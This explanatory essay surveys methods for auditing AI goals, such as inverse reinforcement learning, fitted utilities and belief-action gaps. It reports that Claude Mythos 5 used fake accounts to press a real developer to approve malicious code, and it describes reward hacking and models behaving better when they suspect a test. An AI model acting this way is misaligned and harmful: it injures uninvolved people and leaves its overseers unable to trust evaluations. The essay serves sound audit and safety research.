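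People can also correct their own profiles, although few do so without help. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that lets viewers of YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, state what they want to see more or less of. Fifteen people used it for ten days. One group had to remember to update their preferences and made an average of 0.14 changes each. The other group received brief prompts while watching and averaged 11.5. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed in the prompted group and 20% in the other. The sample was small, and the prompted version also adjusted the feed automatically, so the prompts don't account for the whole difference. To influence YouTube's algorithm, the extension had to simulate viewing behaviour that matched people's stated preferences.

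The way a system asks people what they want also affects how well the result suits them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the ordinary one 29% of the time. People who set their preferences through a structured form were almost evenly split. Since people may construct a preference in response to the question, their answers are also only evidence of what they value.

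A label such as "impulsive" is harder for people to correct than a list of favourite topics, because they may not know how they make decisions. But they often know why they did a particular thing, so if the lender showed the nurse the purchases behind her label, she could explain that she works nights.

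## What mistakes cost when AI agents are profiled

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked real people who had no part in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. The model may have mistaken the developer for part of the test, or it may have recognised that the developer was an outsider and gone ahead anyway.

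In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and ran the model through it again, which nobody can do with a person. They also asked it questions about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A false belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks, but they don't establish a harmful aim either, because a model may fail to use what it knows in the middle of a task.

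Developers want to infer a language model's goals because they don't write those goals into it. They train it on text, reward the outputs they like, and then have to find out what the model tends to do. Nobody can test every situation an agent will meet, so a correct account of its goals would be very useful for predicting what it will do in untested ones.

An auditor of an AI system has three advantages over someone studying a person. The auditor can rerun the system with one detail changed, sometimes knows the reward it was trained on, and can inspect its internal activity. The first advantage matters because an observer who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, provided that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and carries the same goal into every new environment. Arghal and colleagues, who point out these conditions, think language-model agents are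 unlikely to meet them.

### Wrong aims, wrong beliefs, or neither

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate the possible causes of a bad move. They had GPT-OSS-20B, the model that went after useless keys, navigate a maze where it needed a key to open a door. The model could go wrong by misjudging the state of the maze, by valuing the wrong squares, or by choosing a move that didn't fit its own beliefs and values.

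They estimated the model's beliefs with classifiers applied to its internal activity, and its values with IRL. For the IRL, they assumed the model was Boltzmann-rational, but used the value of the next state in place of the Q-value. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best one and split the shortfall into two parts. The first, the belief–action gap, is the value lost by not choosing the best single move given the model's beliefs. The second is the value the model would gain by knowing the state for certain.

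| Average over 3,194 decisions | Move chosen without reasoning | Move chosen after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Cost of uncertainty about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Without reasoning, most of the shortfall came from moves that didn't fit the model's apparent beliefs and values. Reasoning reduced this part considerably, although the classifiers were less precise at identifying the model's position afterwards. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. An auditor who saw only the move might have concluded that the model couldn't see the wall.

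However, the inferred values correctly predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. If IRL infers the model's values incorrectly, a sensible move will look like a gap between belief and action. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements alone can't identify the cause of each failure.

### Treating text as behaviour

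Language models mostly write, so researchers applying IRL to them have to decide what counts as an action. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next word or piece of a word as the action, and a score for the text as the reward.

They studied models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, a reward model that imitates human judgements scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used a toxicity classifier as the reward model, so they knew the reward they were trying to recover. Their algorithm compared toxic and non-toxic text and looked for weights *w* in

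R(text) = w · h(text) + b,

where *h* is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the text internally. It adjusted the weights until non-toxic text scored higher by a clear margin, with a heavier penalty for errors that favoured toxic text.

The reward recovered from a model with 70 million parameters classified 84.2% of test sentences correctly, and the reward recovered from a model with 410 million classified 88.5% correctly. When the researchers trained the smaller model on its recovered reward, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward had lowered it only to 22.2%.

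These models are tiny, and the algorithm learned from sentences already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. A real auditor wouldn't be told in advance which difference to look for. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone auditing an unknown model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest. But an auditor who doesn't suspect a model of flattery is unlikely to choose prompts that would reveal it.

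They also found that the reward was not identifiable. Training the algorithm for 60 rounds on the smaller model produced 60 versions of the reward. They compared eight that classified text about equally well, and some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded pleasant text. That difference may be harmless, because scoring pleasant text +5 and toxic text −15 leads to the same choice between a pleasant and a toxic answer as scoring them +15 and −5. It matters if the versions also disagree about which of two pleasant answers is better. The researchers see the variety as a strength because developers can pick the version that suits their task. This makes sense for training a new model, but an auditor needs to know which version, if any, describes the model being audited.

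A follow-up by some of the same researchers reports a whole distribution of rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat each complete answer as a single action and start with a broad prior over the weights. They then update it by Bayes' rule on pairs of answers, one from a model before training against toxicity and one from the model after it. The probability that the trained model's answer is the preferred one is

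1 / (1 + exp(−α × [R(after) − R(before)])),

with α fixed in advance. They split the pairs into five batches, and the distribution narrowed with each batch.

To see whether the narrowing mattered, the researchers trained new models on the average reward after each batch. The model trained on the first batch's reward engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way nobody intended. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit.And....". Models trained on the later rewards wrote fluent text that was about as free of toxicity as text from a model trained on the true reward. The method's uncertainty also rose for text unlike its training data, which would help an auditor see where not to rely on it.

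The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. When the test was for helpfulness instead of toxicity, the recovered reward ranked only about 73% of pairs correctly, and a larger model barely improved this. As with any Bayesian method, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong answer if the assumptions about the reward or the model's choices are wrong.

### Why the training reward may not be the goal

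Bou and colleagues' experiments support the claim that their method recovers something close to the reward used in training, at least for toxicity. Bou and colleagues conclude that it recovers a faithful representation of the model's "true alignment objective", but the experiments don't show that the model pursues that reward.

Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on a reward for polite replies. Training could produce a system that tries to treat customers politely, one that uses polite phrases out of habit, without trying to achieve anything, or one that writes whatever will please the grader. If all three write the same replies in training, IRL will return the same reward function for each. But they could behave very differently once a customer needs to hear something unwelcome, or once the third system concludes that nobody is grading it.

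Training a new model on the recovered reward shows that the reward can produce the behaviour, but this would be true whichever of the three systems the replies came from, so it doesn't identify the system. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against the same confusion in *Utility Engineering*, where they write that reward models "should not be conflated with an LLM's own internal values".

Knowing the training reward still helps an auditor choose what to test. If the reward came from a classifier, the auditor can look for cases the classifier gets wrong, such as an insult in very courteous language that it would reward. A model that avoids the insult isn't simply maximizing the classifier's score. If the model writes it, the auditor would need further tests to tell whether it is maximizing the score or has just learned a bad habit.

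### Asking a model to choose

Auditors can also ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers and fit a utility, a single numerical score, to each outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, using outcomes that included policies and saving the lives of people of various nationalities. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

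They then tested whether these preferences affected anything else. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
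|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but harmful outcomes did make their work worse, so they weren't ignoring the stakes entirely. The fitted utilities predicted more choices of the same kind very well but did not predict how hard a model would work, which seriously limits their use to an auditor who wants to know what an agent will try to bring about.

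Zhou and Ackerman took their fitting method from *Utility Engineering*, which reached a more alarming conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. They assumed that the utility of each outcome *x* varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

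where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, and in open-ended questions they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Their most striking result was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving *N* people from each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means their *b* values differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. When the number of lives has little effect on the choices, *a* is small, so a slight preference for one country can produce a large exchange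 rate. For example, with *a* at 0.1 and a combined standard deviation of 1 for the two utilities, a model that favoured Japan in only 59% of choices between equal numbers of people would have a rate of ten to one.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured lives in some countries over others, much as in the original study, when it answered on a four-point scale without a neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral in 100% of comparisons. In surveys of five leading models on other subjects, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

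Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the neutral answer reveals less. They had already noted that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, as a prejudiced person might. Behaviour on these two scales can't show whether the lean comes from a hidden preference or is an arbitrary response to a forced choice. In practice, an auditor should ask which format is closer to how people will use the system. A hospital that let a model allocate beds with no option to call a tie would have to worry about the lean whatever its origin.

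More recently, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) challenged the idea that a model has a single set of utilities. The researchers gave seven models dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise can produce an occasional cycle like this. But if choices come from a single set of utilities plus independent noise, and A usually beats B while B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. All seven models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed.

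A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS-20B behaved roughly as if it switched between four rankings, while Google's Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb many people's conflicting values from their training data, but that can't be the whole explanation. Some models also needed several rankings, in one case nearly five, for the question of which American city has more inhabitants. The right answer there doesn't depend on anybody's values, so some of the rankings probably reflect different ways of guessing.

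A single ranking can predict most of a model's choices, as it did for Zhou and Ackerman, but miss a systematic pattern in the rest. An auditor who averaged several rankings might report that a model has mild preferences when it has strong and opposite ones on different occasions.

### When the model suspects a test

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic inspected the internal activity of its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts.

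It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, from a single environment, very tentative. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in safety evaluations because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated.

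In inverse reinforcement learning, a model's belief that it is being tested is part of the state. If nearly all the recorded behaviour comes from states in which the model holds that belief, we can infer very little about its rewards in states where it doesn't, and collecting more of the same records doesn't help.

### Clearing the harmful and condemning the incompetent

Arghal and colleagues describe how an auditor can misjudge a system's aims. The auditor may clear a system with harmful aims because it behaves well while doing so serves those aims, or condemn a system with good aims because it fails at a task that is too hard for it.

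The verdict also affects what the developer does next.

| | Auditor blames incompetence | Auditor blames harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is incompetent** | The developer improves its skills, which fixes the fault | The developer holds it back or retrains its aims, and the fault remains |
| **The system has harmful aims** | The developer improves its skills, which makes it more dangerous | The developer holds it back |

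Judging a harmful system safe is usually worse than judging a harmless one harmful. The harm grows with the system's abilities and may be irreversible, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A developer who wrongly rejects a harmless system can release it later, but the mistake still deprives users of the system's help, and a developer who sees many false alarms may stop taking audits seriously.

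Some invented numbers show how the two errors trade off. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 systems have harmful aims. Releasing one of these causes a loss of 1,000 units, and holding back a harmless system causes a loss of 10. An audit catches 18 of the 20 harmful systems and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

| Policy | Harmful systems released | Harmless systems held back | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
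| Release everything | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Hold everything back | 0 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Follow the audit | 2 | 98 | 2,980 |
| Follow the audit, but 9 of the 18 notice the test and behave well | 11 | 98 | 11,980 |

In the third row, the audit is well worth doing, although 84% of the systems it flags are harmless. In the last row, it is worse than holding back every system. Systems that recognise the test add only to the more harmful kind of error, so the auditor would see fewer alarms and might take that as a good sign.

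A developer doesn't always need to know whether a system's bad behaviour comes from its aims or from incompetence. A system that attacks strangers because it wrongly thinks they are simulated is unsafe to release, whatever its aims. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The distinction matters more for deciding how to repair the system and for predicting what it will do when it becomes more capable.

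### What a sound audit would add

An auditor can test whether incompetence explains a failure by changing what is at stake while keeping the difficulty the same. Arghal and colleagues used a simple version of this control when they reflected and rotated their mazes and swapped the start with the goal. These changes left the mazes equally hard, and the model's performance did not change significantly. An auditor could also compare how well a system finds faults in its own code and in another system's code of the same length and quality. If it misses faults only in its own code, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

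The auditor also needs evidence about what the system believed. The system's written reasoning is one source, but Mythos 5's invalid justifications show that it can be unreliable. In the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model typically settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning, long before it stated a decision, so text from the second half may describe a choice the model had already made.

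Reading beliefs from internal activity avoids this problem but raises another, because a classifier may find information that the model never uses. Okcu and colleagues tested this with two interventions. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its move usually followed the new text. Editing the internal activity they had read its beliefs from gave them only limited control over the move. An auditor who claims that a belief caused an action should be able to change the action by changing the belief.

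For fitted utilities, the auditor should vary the wording, allow neutral answers, and test whether the preferences affect anything other than further choices of the same kind. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before they see the results, and that others try to make the evaluation give a different answer. Both practices would make it harder to report only the format that produced a striking result.

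Audits should also measure how suspicion of a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness of a test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Auditors could run the same tasks with and without cues that suggest a test, and could also examine records from ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect one.

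Finally, auditors can practise on systems whose goals are already known. Joselowitz and colleagues could score their method because they had chosen the training reward. A harder test would use several models that behave alike in training for different reasons, such as habit, pursuit of the intended goal or pursuit of the grader's approval. The developers would have to confirm these differences using situations they kept from the auditors, who would then try to match each model to its reason.
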